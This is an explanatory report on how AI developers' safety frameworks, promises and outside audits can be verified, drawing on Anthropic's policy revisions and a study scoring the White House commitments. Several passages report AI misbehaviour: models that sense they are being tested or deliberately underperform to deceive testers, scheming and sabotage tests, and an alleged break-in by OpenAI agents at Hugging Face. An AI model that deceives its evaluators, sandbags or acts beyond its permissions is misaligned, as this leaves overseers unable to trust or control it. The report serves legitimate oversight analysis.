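# Can AI developers' self-regulation and outside oversight verify each other?

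## What do self-regulation, oversight and verification mean in AI development?

Self-regulation in AI development means that a company sets its own safety rules and has its own staff check whether it follows them. Outside oversight means that people the company does not employ do the checking, such as evaluators, auditors, government institutes, regulators and courts. This report is about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which all now combine some self-regulation with some outside oversight. It is much less clear how far either can verify that the other works.

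In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. Anthropic's staff can check this claim against the model, the training records and the test logs, but they work for the company that sells the model. A university researcher with a Claude subscription has no such conflict of interest, but can see only the public product's answers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the section of the report that makes this argument from outside Anthropic, and then published an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. Whether METR could have shown the claim to be false depends on what its reviewers could see and were free to publish.

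### Who does the checking

Inside a developer, safety teams test the models and build the safeguards. Internal auditors, where a company has them, check whether other departments followed the company's rules. The board can overrule management, at least formally. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for instance, is an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the committee will receive the nonprofit lab's complete findings, including those the public will not see.

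These insiders know far more than any outsider does, but a developer judges whether its own model is too risky to release while also pursuing speed and market position. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how this pressures safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. It also points to groupthink, in which members of close teams keep their doubts to themselves.

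There are few outside evaluators, perhaps a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR tests what models can do and reviews developers' reasoning about risk. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses misalignment (a model pursuing ends its developer did not intend) in AI agents that the companies use in-house. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. The assessments in its *Scheming research* include a July 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage.

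Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release. Neither is a regulator, and they test models by agreement with the developers. Brundage and colleagues credit the two with finding safety issues that developers then fixed before launch. The US government has since sought more access. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that an executive order of June 2026 directed a group under the National Security Agency to design a framework that would give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release.

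Regulators and courts have powers that evaluators lack. Where a statute allows it, a regulator can demand documents and fine a company, and a court can order disclosure and hear witnesses under oath. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that 80 incidents showed a loss of control, including the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state now has to prove that allegation.

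These arrangements are recent. In July 2023, several leading developers made voluntary public commitments at the White House. That September, Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as the first of its kind. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own safety frameworks. California enacted a law on frontier developers, SB 53, in 2025, and New York finalised its RAISE Act in 2026. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI agreed to host embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a developer for a period.

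### What developers publish and what checkers do

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these frameworks as centred on capability thresholds, which are abilities that a developer names in advance because they would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. The usual example is the ability to help people with only basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls such policies if-then commitments, because the company commits to specific protections if a model has a specific capability. He concedes that many are vague and thinly justified, but thinks this is tolerable in a first version, provided the company keeps revising it.

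A system card is the document that a developer publishes alongside a model to report its tests and safeguards. Its weakness is that details of how the company reached its results can be scant, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes. A risk report goes further than a system card by using the results and the developer's own practices to argue for a conclusion about how much danger there is. The Anthropic claim about Claude Opus 4.6 comes from a risk report.

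People in the field use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, but the terms are worth distinguishing. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, though Brundage and colleagues use the word more widely, for any activity that measures properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. Verification means establishing whether a particular claim is true, using evidence that the claimant does not fully control. For example, measuring how often a model finds security holes in software is evaluation, while checking a developer's claim that it ran its own security tests before the release date is verification.

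An audit uses non-public information to examine an organisation's claims and practices against a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues add that companies must have strong incentives to meet that standard. Auditors need non-public information because developers have some good reasons to leave safety-relevant information out of what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of this information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

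Verification produces a finding, and enforcement means acting on it, for example by fining the company or keeping the model off the market. METR can publish its view that an argument of Anthropic's is weak, but it has no power to stop a release. The White House accord that executives of six companies signed in September 2026 has the same gap. The signatories pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but NPR reports that the document signalled no government regulation for now. According to The Decoder's summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants both mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency that could block or pull a model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. Such an agency would be guessing if it had no reliable findings. Even when nobody has to act on a reliable finding, it can still embarrass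 a company, which has some value, though it is hard to say how much.

### Four conditions for verification

For one party to verify what another claims, four things have to hold:

1. The claim is specific enough to be false.
2. There is evidence that bears on it.
3. The party under examination could not have shaped that evidence unnoticed.
4. The checker is able and willing to report a failure.

A safety claim can be checked only if it is specific enough to be proved wrong. "Our monitors covered every internal run in March" meets this standard, since a single uncovered run would refute it. "The risk is low" is too vague to check unless the developer also says which risk, from which model, in whose hands and compared with what. The design in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) depends on specific claims, because evaluators try to verify or falsify them. For its work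 at OpenAI, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) breaks one broad worry, that models might subvert their developer's control, into narrower questions that could each have an awkward answer. They ask whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

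A claim can be specific but poorly supported. Anthropic concluded that its model Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would add to alignment risk, and said it was only moderately confident. Finding one such tendency could prove that wrong. But a post from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, argues that the usual evidence for such a conclusion, which comes from capability tests and auditing games, does not strongly support it. In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden flaw in a model and another team tries to find it.

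Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, explain why a test result often doesn't fully support the claim based on it. Suppose a model does badly on a virology quiz, and its developer concludes that it could not help anyone make a biological weapon. The conclusion holds only if the developer has thought of all the important ways the model could help (comprehensive threat modelling), if quiz scores track usefulness in a real laboratory (proxy task validity), and if the testers got performance from the model as good as a determined user could get (adequate elicitation). Barnett and Thiergart think that developers cannot currently justify many such assumptions, and that evaluation-based regulation should halt development when they can't.

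Karnofsky would find that premature. He argues that mature risk management could take decades, and that rough commitments that improve quickly may reduce more of the danger in the meantime. This policy disagreement matters less for verification, because both positions need developers to write down their reasoning. Outsiders can do little to test an assumption unless it is written down. Karnofsky suggests judging companies partly by whether they list their open questions and eventually resolve them. In a post on trustworthy third-party evaluations, OpenAI likewise asks that evaluation reports state which claim the test setup was meant to examine, since the tools and software around a model can change its results.

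The timing of a test also limits what it can show. Until recently, outsiders often examined only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally, and that others depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A clean result on the final version is good evidence about that version, but it doesn't show what an earlier version did on the company's own network.

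The evidence must also be hard to doctor unnoticed. The condition covers only unnoticed changes because an outsider who depends on a developer for access can never remove the developer's influence altogether. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially affect the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. An evaluator can at least disclose that influence. Transluce, for example, says it will report which access it asked for at OpenAI, what OpenAI granted or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

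Disclosure of this kind leaves out whatever the evaluator did not know to ask for. Brundage and colleagues call the difficulty of confirming that a company has disclosed all its relevant systems, training runs and decisions the completeness problem. They propose four grades of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest the auditor could rule out materially significant deception. They place the best current practice at AAL-1 and consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. By their assessment, then, nobody can currently rule out that a determined developer has misled its auditor.

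An AI model may recognise that it is being tested, a complication financial auditors do not face. In an open statement quoted by NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where they believe nobody is watching. The evidence could then mislead both the developer and the outsider, even if both act in good faith. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses part of the problem. As Apollo Research (2026) explains, the code calls for test methods that minimise the chance of a model deceiving its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming (known as sandbagging).

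Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists Anthropic's own requirements for evaluators: expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish. Expertise, access and freedom to publish make an evaluator able to report a failure, while independence affects whether she is willing to. For Anthropic, independence includes holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Expertise and independence can conflict. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the systems assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. Anthropic's requirements also cover only the evaluator and her working conditions, and even a fully qualified evaluator working inside the company can't check a claim that is too vague to be false.

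### Checking in both directions

Verifying each other involves two tasks. Outsiders check whether a model is as safe as its developer claims, or whether the developer followed its own framework. Developers check whether an outside evaluator is competent, can keep a secret, has a conflict of interest and has got the result right. Developers have good reason to do this, because evaluators make mistakes, and badly chosen testing tools can make a model look weaker or more dangerous than it is. Evaluators may also work for a rival. According to Clubic, Anthropic generally keeps details of its model architecture from embedded evaluators for that reason.

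The four conditions also apply when a developer checks an outside evaluator's work. An evaluator's verdict that a safeguard is "inadequate" is as uninformative as a developer's "low risk" until she says what the safeguard failed to stop. The developer also needs to see enough of her method to find an error in it.

But the two sides do not hold equal power. Under the Transluce agreement, OpenAI screens and approves the staff who will examine it, checking for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant further access, sees the report before publication, and can request redactions and the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. These powers help OpenAI check its examiners, but each could also let it influence what they find or what the public reads. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report and may say publicly if the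 restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. METR has firmer terms at Anthropic, where it can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

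## How does a promise to follow a rule differ from demonstrated compliance?

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that its stricter safety levels might require proof that testers had tried and failed to get a model to help cause a catastrophe, "as opposed to merely a commitment to perform red-teaming". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic was distinguishing a promise to run a test from evidence that the model had passed it. A developer can take some of the steps between the two without taking the rest.

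### Five steps from a promise to lower risk

Suppose a developer has a rule that it will test each notably more capable model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and will add stronger safeguards if it can't rule that ability out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, contained a rule of this kind. Five different things could be true of it:

1. The developer promises to run the tests and act on the results.
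2. It has a written procedure that its staff can follow.
3. It has a record showing that staff followed the procedure for a particular model.
4. Someone outside the company confirms that the record is accurate and complete.
5. There is evidence that following the procedure made a biological attack less likely.

A developer can make the promise without having much of a procedure. A company that ran only a short quiz before a launch could truthfully say, "We test our models for biological risk." Version 2.2 was far more specific. It required full testing once a model's "effective compute", a measure that combines raw computing power with better algorithms, had grown fourfold since the last fully tested model, or once six months of other improvements had built up. Staff then had to map the ways an attacker might use the model, test copies without the usual safety training, and estimate how much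 the scores would rise with further work. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, received the staff's report and made the final decision.

Staff can also fall short of a detailed procedure. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several lapses. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic ways of getting good performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

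The list is evidence of Anthropic's candour, but it came from Anthropic, and an outsider could not tell whether it was complete. To address this, Anthropic said in version 2.2 that about once a year it would commission a third party to assess whether it had kept its main procedural commitments. In the biological example, the reviewer might compare the dates in the test report with the computer logs. If the logs showed that staff had tested an earlier version of the model than the one they released, there would be a test report, but the reviewer could not confirm it.

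Even a confirmed record of compliance is weak evidence that a model is safe. Anthropic specified that the annual review would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and it kept that wording in 2026. Procedural compliance means carrying out the steps a rule prescribes, whether or not they reduce the risk. A clean review would establish that staff ran the biology tests and sent the report to the right people, but not that the tests could identify a dangerous model.

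Anthropic has given reasons to doubt that developers can demonstrate compliance. In announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that passing these tests doesn't show the risk is high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

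A test doesn't stop anyone from building a weapon, so the rule can lower the risk only through what the developer does next. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger safeguards, including classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers. To show that the classifiers made an attack less likely, someone would need to compare how far determined people get with and without them, and check whether blocked users turn to another company's model.

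A developer can also break a procedure and end up with better evidence. Anthropic says the three-day delay in 2024 gave its teams time to get better performance from the model, which improved the evaluations. If that is right, an auditor would have been correct to mark the deadline as missed, but a developer that rushed to meet it would have learned less about its model.

### Why a promise alone is weak evidence

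Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it requires no sacrifice and does not bind the speaker. Cheap talk can be true, and it can be useful between people who want the same thing, but a listener learns little from it when everyone gains from saying the same words. A developer with a reputation for safety can expect easier recruitment and a friendlier hearing from legislators, so a careless developer has as much reason to promise caution as a careful one. For example, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access, the pledge itself required very little of OpenAI, whereas providing the access would take up staff time and might produce embarrassing findings.

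A costly signal is more informative because it is harder to send for those who lack the quality it is meant to show. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 example, an employer can learn something about a worker's ability from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able students find it easier to complete. Expense alone doesn't make a signal informative, since a reckless developer can buy a safety advertising campaign for the same price as a careful one. Opening the test logs to an auditor, however, is much harder for a developer that never ran the tests.

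In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. If outsiders could have seen money set aside for this, they would have had better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than the promise itself.

An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that half of 1,000 developers reliably follow their own safety rules. Among the reliable developers, 95% publicly promise to follow their rules, as do 90% of the unreliable ones. An auditor then examines every developer that made the promise. Strict and lax auditors both pass 95% of the reliable developers, but a strict auditor passes 30% of the unreliable ones and a lax auditor passes 80%.

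| What an observer knows about a developer | Reliable developers that fit | Unreliable developers that fit | Chance that it is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| It made the promise | 475 | 450 | 51% |
| It made the promise and passed the strict audit | 451 | 135 | 77% |
| It made the promise and passed the lax audit | 451 | 360 | 56% |

The promise changes the observer's belief by about one percentage point, because nearly every developer makes it. Silence would be more informative, since only 25 of the 75 silent developers are reliable. The two auditors treat reliable developers identically, so the gap between 77% and 56% comes entirely from how often each catches an unreliable one.

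The same calculation works with odds. The observer starts at even odds and multiplies them by the pass rate for reliable developers divided by the pass rate for unreliable ones. That ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, for the promise; 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, for the strict audit; and about 1.2 for the lax audit. This assumes that, among developers of the same type, those that made the promise are as likely to pass as the rest.

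Nearly a quarter of the developers that pass even the strict audit are unreliable. A failure is stronger evidence than a pass, because only about 7% of the developers that fail are reliable. Nobody knows the real rates for audits of AI developers, and an auditor who sees only the documents a company chooses to hand over may be closer to the lax auditor.

### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

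Real developers can also rewrite their promises, which the invented developers never do. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called its commitment to pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company has since changed that commitment a good deal.

In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with the matching safety procedures. If tests showed that a model was close to the next danger level and the security for that level wasn't ready, the company would stop training. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and consider deleting them. Rivals' behaviour would not normally excuse Anthropic from these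 commitments. In a footnote on how to measure risk, it excluded other companies' language models from the comparison to avoid a "race to the bottom". Anthropic would loosen the commitments substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

By version 2.2, in May 2025, the exception was wider. Anthropic still promised to pause training if its security wasn't ready, and to withdraw a model if temporary safeguards could not contain the risk. But a footnote now allowed it to lower the required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall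 level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the general commitment. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. The first group includes maintaining or improving its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The promises to delay remain in an appendix but cover only "highly capable" models, which for now means those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

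| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | What rivals' behaviour could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever the safeguards for a model's danger level were not ready | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Training: until the required security was ready. Release: if neither the required nor equivalent temporary safeguards were in place | Anthropic could lower the required safeguards if a rival went ahead without them |
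| 3.0 (February 2026) | For highly capable models only: if it has a significant lead and cannot argue strongly that the risk is contained, or if its protections fall short of those of rivals that all have strong ones | The duty to delay depends on how close the rivals are and how safe they are |

Under the 2026 conditions, a model could cross the danger threshold in the biological tests without triggering any promise to delay, although Anthropic still plans to have safeguards in place. These conditions are also harder to check. An outsider with enough access could have established whether a model had crossed the 2023 threshold and whether the safeguards were ready. The 2026 conditions depend on what Anthropic believes about its lead and about its rivals' safety work, much of which it cannot see. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether the conditions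 apply.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. It had always had that freedom, which doesn't commit it to anything outsiders could hold it to. In July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still included the appendix on competitors.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not arisen yet, but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

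In the announcement, Anthropic also wrote that it had hoped reaching a danger threshold would give it the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. But it said it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the US federal government was more interested in competitiveness and growth. A single company may also be unable to implement some of the higher-level safeguards. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

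The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many of those who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Many now expect Anthropic to make some effort, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. Other companies can also ask why they should make a commitment that Anthropic would not keep. The critics had not misread the original policy, because *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a summary by the research organisation GovAI, also describes it as a commitment to pause if adequate protections weren't ready in time.

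Anthropic's argument about pausing alone is plausible, but it could have made the same argument in 2023, when it was already worried about a race to the bottom and made the promise anyway. By its own account, the safeguards it has put in place so far came at a reasonable cost, and it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where the cost might be prohibitive. Nobody saw whether it would keep the promise when the cost was high, which is when the promise would have mattered most. In its favour, Anthropic made the change openly. Outsiders would have found the retreat much harder to see if it had kept the wording and quietly weakened the definitions.

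### Does keeping to a revised rule count as compliance?

Conduct that meets a revised rule counts as compliance with that rule from the day the revision took effect. Anthropic's policy has always allowed changes if the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance, and the company publishes them. If the company followed those steps in February 2026, it did not breach the policy by rewriting it. But anyone who took a job at Anthropic because of the 2023 promise has still lost what they were relying on.

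Smaller revisions raise the same problem. After the late evaluations of 2024, Anthropic extended the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Evaluations three days late under the old rule would be almost three months early under the new one. On 14 May 2025, the same month it put its stronger safeguards into effect, Anthropic reduced the range of people its stronger security standard had to stop from stealing model weights. The standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been realistic about what was achievable, but an auditor using the new text could have passed a company that would have failed under the old one.

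Some revisions have made the policy stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to approve its choice of outside reviewers. In July it began requiring its public risk reports to show where it had removed material, but the same update let it share the full reports with as few as 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to read them.

A verdict of "compliant" is therefore not enough on its own. The auditor should also state which version of the framework was in force when the developer acted, check whether the developer followed its own amendment procedure, and list anything the new version permits that the old one forbade. Where a law requires developers to follow their published frameworks, regulators will also have to decide which version counts.

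All of this requires a public history of the changes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve companies' frameworks and found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. They point out that without a change log, outsiders can't easily distinguish reasonable adaptation from retreat. Anthropic keeps a log and explains its changes. It also links to marked-up comparisons for five of the nine versions, but not for version 3.0, which rewrote the whole policy.

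### Should commitments come early, or be checkable from the start?

Karnofsky would excuse much of this revision, because he defends rough, early commitments. He notes that nuclear regulators can estimate the chance of a limited set of reactor accidents, and drug regulators can measure defined effects in patients. Nobody has comparable data on AI systems that do not exist yet, and by the time they do, the danger may already be serious. He is therefore unconvinced by calls either to halt AI or to leave it unregulated until risk management matures. He would rather have companies release commitments as they release early software, faults included. He wants critics to ask, among other things, how often a company revises its framework.

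Anthropic does very well on that measure, with nine versions of its policy in under three years. Publishing early also affected other companies. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that the policy pushed Anthropic itself to build better classifiers. A company that waited until it had a rigorous policy might have had nothing to publish in 2023.

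Karnofsky also asks companies to resolve the questions they leave open, and Anthropic has done worse at this. In 2023 it promised to define its tests for the next danger level, ASL-4, before training its first ASL-3 models. In March 2025 it dropped the general commitment to work one level ahead, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. In version 3.0 of its policy, it stopped listing specific controls for future levels because it had found this too rigid. It now asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained, but it hasn't settled most of what would make such an argument strong enough.

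The comparison with software is also weak because customers notice when an update makes a product worse and can leave, while most of the people endangered by a weaker safety commitment are not customers, and few of them will read the change log. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks may work better for improving a company internally than for holding it to account. Karnofsky could accept that conclusion and still defend the frameworks, but if they are right, a developer could not offer its framework to the public as an assurance.

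In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) argued that developers should make claims that outsiders can verify. They proposed ten institutional, software and hardware mechanisms to support this, including third-party audits, rewards for people who find safety flaws, shared incident reports, audit trails, and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses.

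Their approach would change what the developer records before testing under the biological testing rule. A rule that requires new tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute can be checked only if someone can measure the rise, and Anthropic describes how to do so as an open research question. A log that staff cannot alter unnoticed could tie each test to a date and an exact model version. An outsider could then check whether the developer had tested the model it released, without relying on the developer's word.

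Developers have taken up these ideas unevenly. Anthropic pays people who find ways around its safeguards, and hundreds have taken part. Audits have begun, but by Brundage's own later grading the best reach only AAL-1, the lowest level. Progress on the audit trail has been slower. In February 2026, nearly six years after the proposal, Anthropic listed complete, central records of its critical development work among its goals, which it describes as nonbinding public targets. Anthropic, at least, has been quicker to adopt mechanisms that help it find its own flaws than to keep records that could show an outsider it had made a false claim.

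## What can outsiders check from what developers publish?

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, to protect the weights from theft and to report publicly on what the models could do. The White House did not arrange for anyone to monitor compliance, so outsiders could judge it only by what the companies chose to publish.

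*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies that made the commitments. The scores are much better evidence of what the companies disclosed than of what they did.

### Turning the White House commitments into 30 questions

The White House's three-page document didn't say what would count as keeping a commitment. For example, the companies agreed to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which could mean many things. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the document's wording. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, two of the authors separately judged whether the company's public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team discussed the rest. They used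 only material that the companies had released by the end of 2024, which ruled out leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

The averages below come from a longer version of the paper dated August 2025, in which Wang and colleagues break the scores down by commitment. The last column roughly indicates how visible compliance would be to outsiders.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Could outsiders see whether a company kept it? |
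|---|---|---|---|
| Test models with internal and outside red teams | 3 | 35% | Partly: companies can publish results, but outsiders rarely see the tests |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 50% | Rarely: much of the information is confidential |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% | Hardly: companies keep security measures secret |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | Usually: a reward scheme needs participants |
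| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% | Often: outsiders can examine the output |
| Report on capabilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% | Yes: the report is what the company promised |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% | Partly: research is visible, but a safety team's authority is not |
| Help with major social problems and AI education | 3 | 35% | Usually: such programmes are public |

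One indicator on model weights is whether a company has an "insider threat detection program", meaning a system for catching employees who might steal or leak the weights. Anthropic got the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had such a programme. Wang and colleagues didn't require evidence that the programme worked, or that it could stop a skilled employee.

OpenAI scored zero on the same indicator, with the explanation "No evidence found", although the source listed beside it is a 2024 article titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". OpenAI may well have been building a programme of this kind, but a press report was not enough for it to get the point. IBM and Nvidia, which sell related security services to customers, also scored zero, because neither clearly said that it used such measures itself.

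### Who scored well

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, satisfying 25 of the 30 indicators. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple came last with 13%. The average was 54% according to the abstract of the version published at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, and 52% according to the August version. This section uses the AIES version, except where the longer one gives more detail.

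The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The first group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both had over 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, companies may have scored highly for things they would have done anyway, and the gap is not evidence that signing changed any company's behaviour.

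The six members of the Frontier Model Forum did better still, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Members earned up to two of the 30 points, or nearly seven percentage points, for belonging to the Forum, because it gives companies a way to share information about risks. This accounts for only a small part of the gap between the two groups.

Protecting model weights had the lowest average score of any commitment. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero, but its results section gives 22.9%. The difference appears to come from Palantir, which is among the 11 companies at zero but receives all three points in the detailed tables of the August version. It receives them by default because, as far as Wang and colleagues knew, it did not develop frontier models. Treating the commitment as not applicable to Palantir raises the industry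 average from 16.7% to exactly 22.9%, an increase of more than a third.

### Non-disclosure and non-compliance

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may have ignored the promise or kept it without telling anyone. If ten of the 16 companies had programmes to detect insider threats but nine didn't disclose them, the public record would look the same as if only one company had a programme.

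A score of zero is stronger evidence of a broken promise when keeping the promise would normally leave a public trace. A company that protects its weights well has good reason not to describe its defences in detail, so silence is weak evidence of neglect. But a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, doesn't work unless outsiders know about it. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average was only 34%, which is probably worse news than the 17% for protecting weights.

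The evidence can be ambiguous even for bounties. Cohere described an invitation-only scheme but scored zero because it published too little about how the scheme worked. Salesforce claimed credit for its bounty programme but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems.

Public reporting is the clearest case, because companies cannot meet reporting commitments in private. OpenAI lost a point here for failing to describe the limitations of its o1 model comprehensively. The scorers had to use their judgement, since OpenAI's system card did discuss several safety challenges.

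Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, included a promise to publish, so a company could keep the others without disclosing that it had. They defend their method by pointing out that the commitments were prominent and public, and that the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. Earning the public's trust was also one of the commitments' stated aims. They add that for each of the three indicators on model weights, at least one company disclosed something relevant, which suggests that the others could say more without making theft easier.

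This is a good argument that companies should disclose more, but a company that discloses nothing hasn't necessarily broken its promises. One that secured its model weights and said nothing kept its promise to protect them, even if outsiders couldn't tell. The 54% average is therefore a better measure of how much the companies disclosed than of how many promises they kept.

Asking the companies can fill some of the gaps, though their replies are still their own accounts. In 2024 a journalist at MIT Technology Review contacted the seven original signatories, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information.

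Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them. They also suggest that companies report on each commitment after six months, so a missing report would itself be a failure. Anthropic already keeps a web page that matches its commitments to its actions. Wang and colleagues praise the page as a model but say it doesn't establish that Anthropic meets their standard.

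### How a company can score well without proof

Wang and colleagues argue that scoring companies only on what they disclose is fairer, because each company controls its score by deciding what to publish. But a company that exaggerates might then score better than a modest one.

Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated content, but those whose models produced no audio or images received all four points automatically. Inflection scored 37% overall, but would have scored 27% without those four indicators. Amazon had a model that generated images and video, and it received a point for saying that every one carried a digital watermark. An outsider could have checked this by generating some images and looking for the watermark, but the scoring method did not require it.

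Wang and colleagues also gave companies points for constructive steps even when their other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, though Wang and colleagues observe that the encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They doubt that commitments this broad mean much.

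Wang and colleagues did sometimes reject a company's account of itself. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models. The researchers counted that as public reporting, because they required information sharing to go beyond what was already public. Outsiders can therefore discover from public documents alone that a company has stretched the meaning of its promise.

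### Grading the safety frameworks

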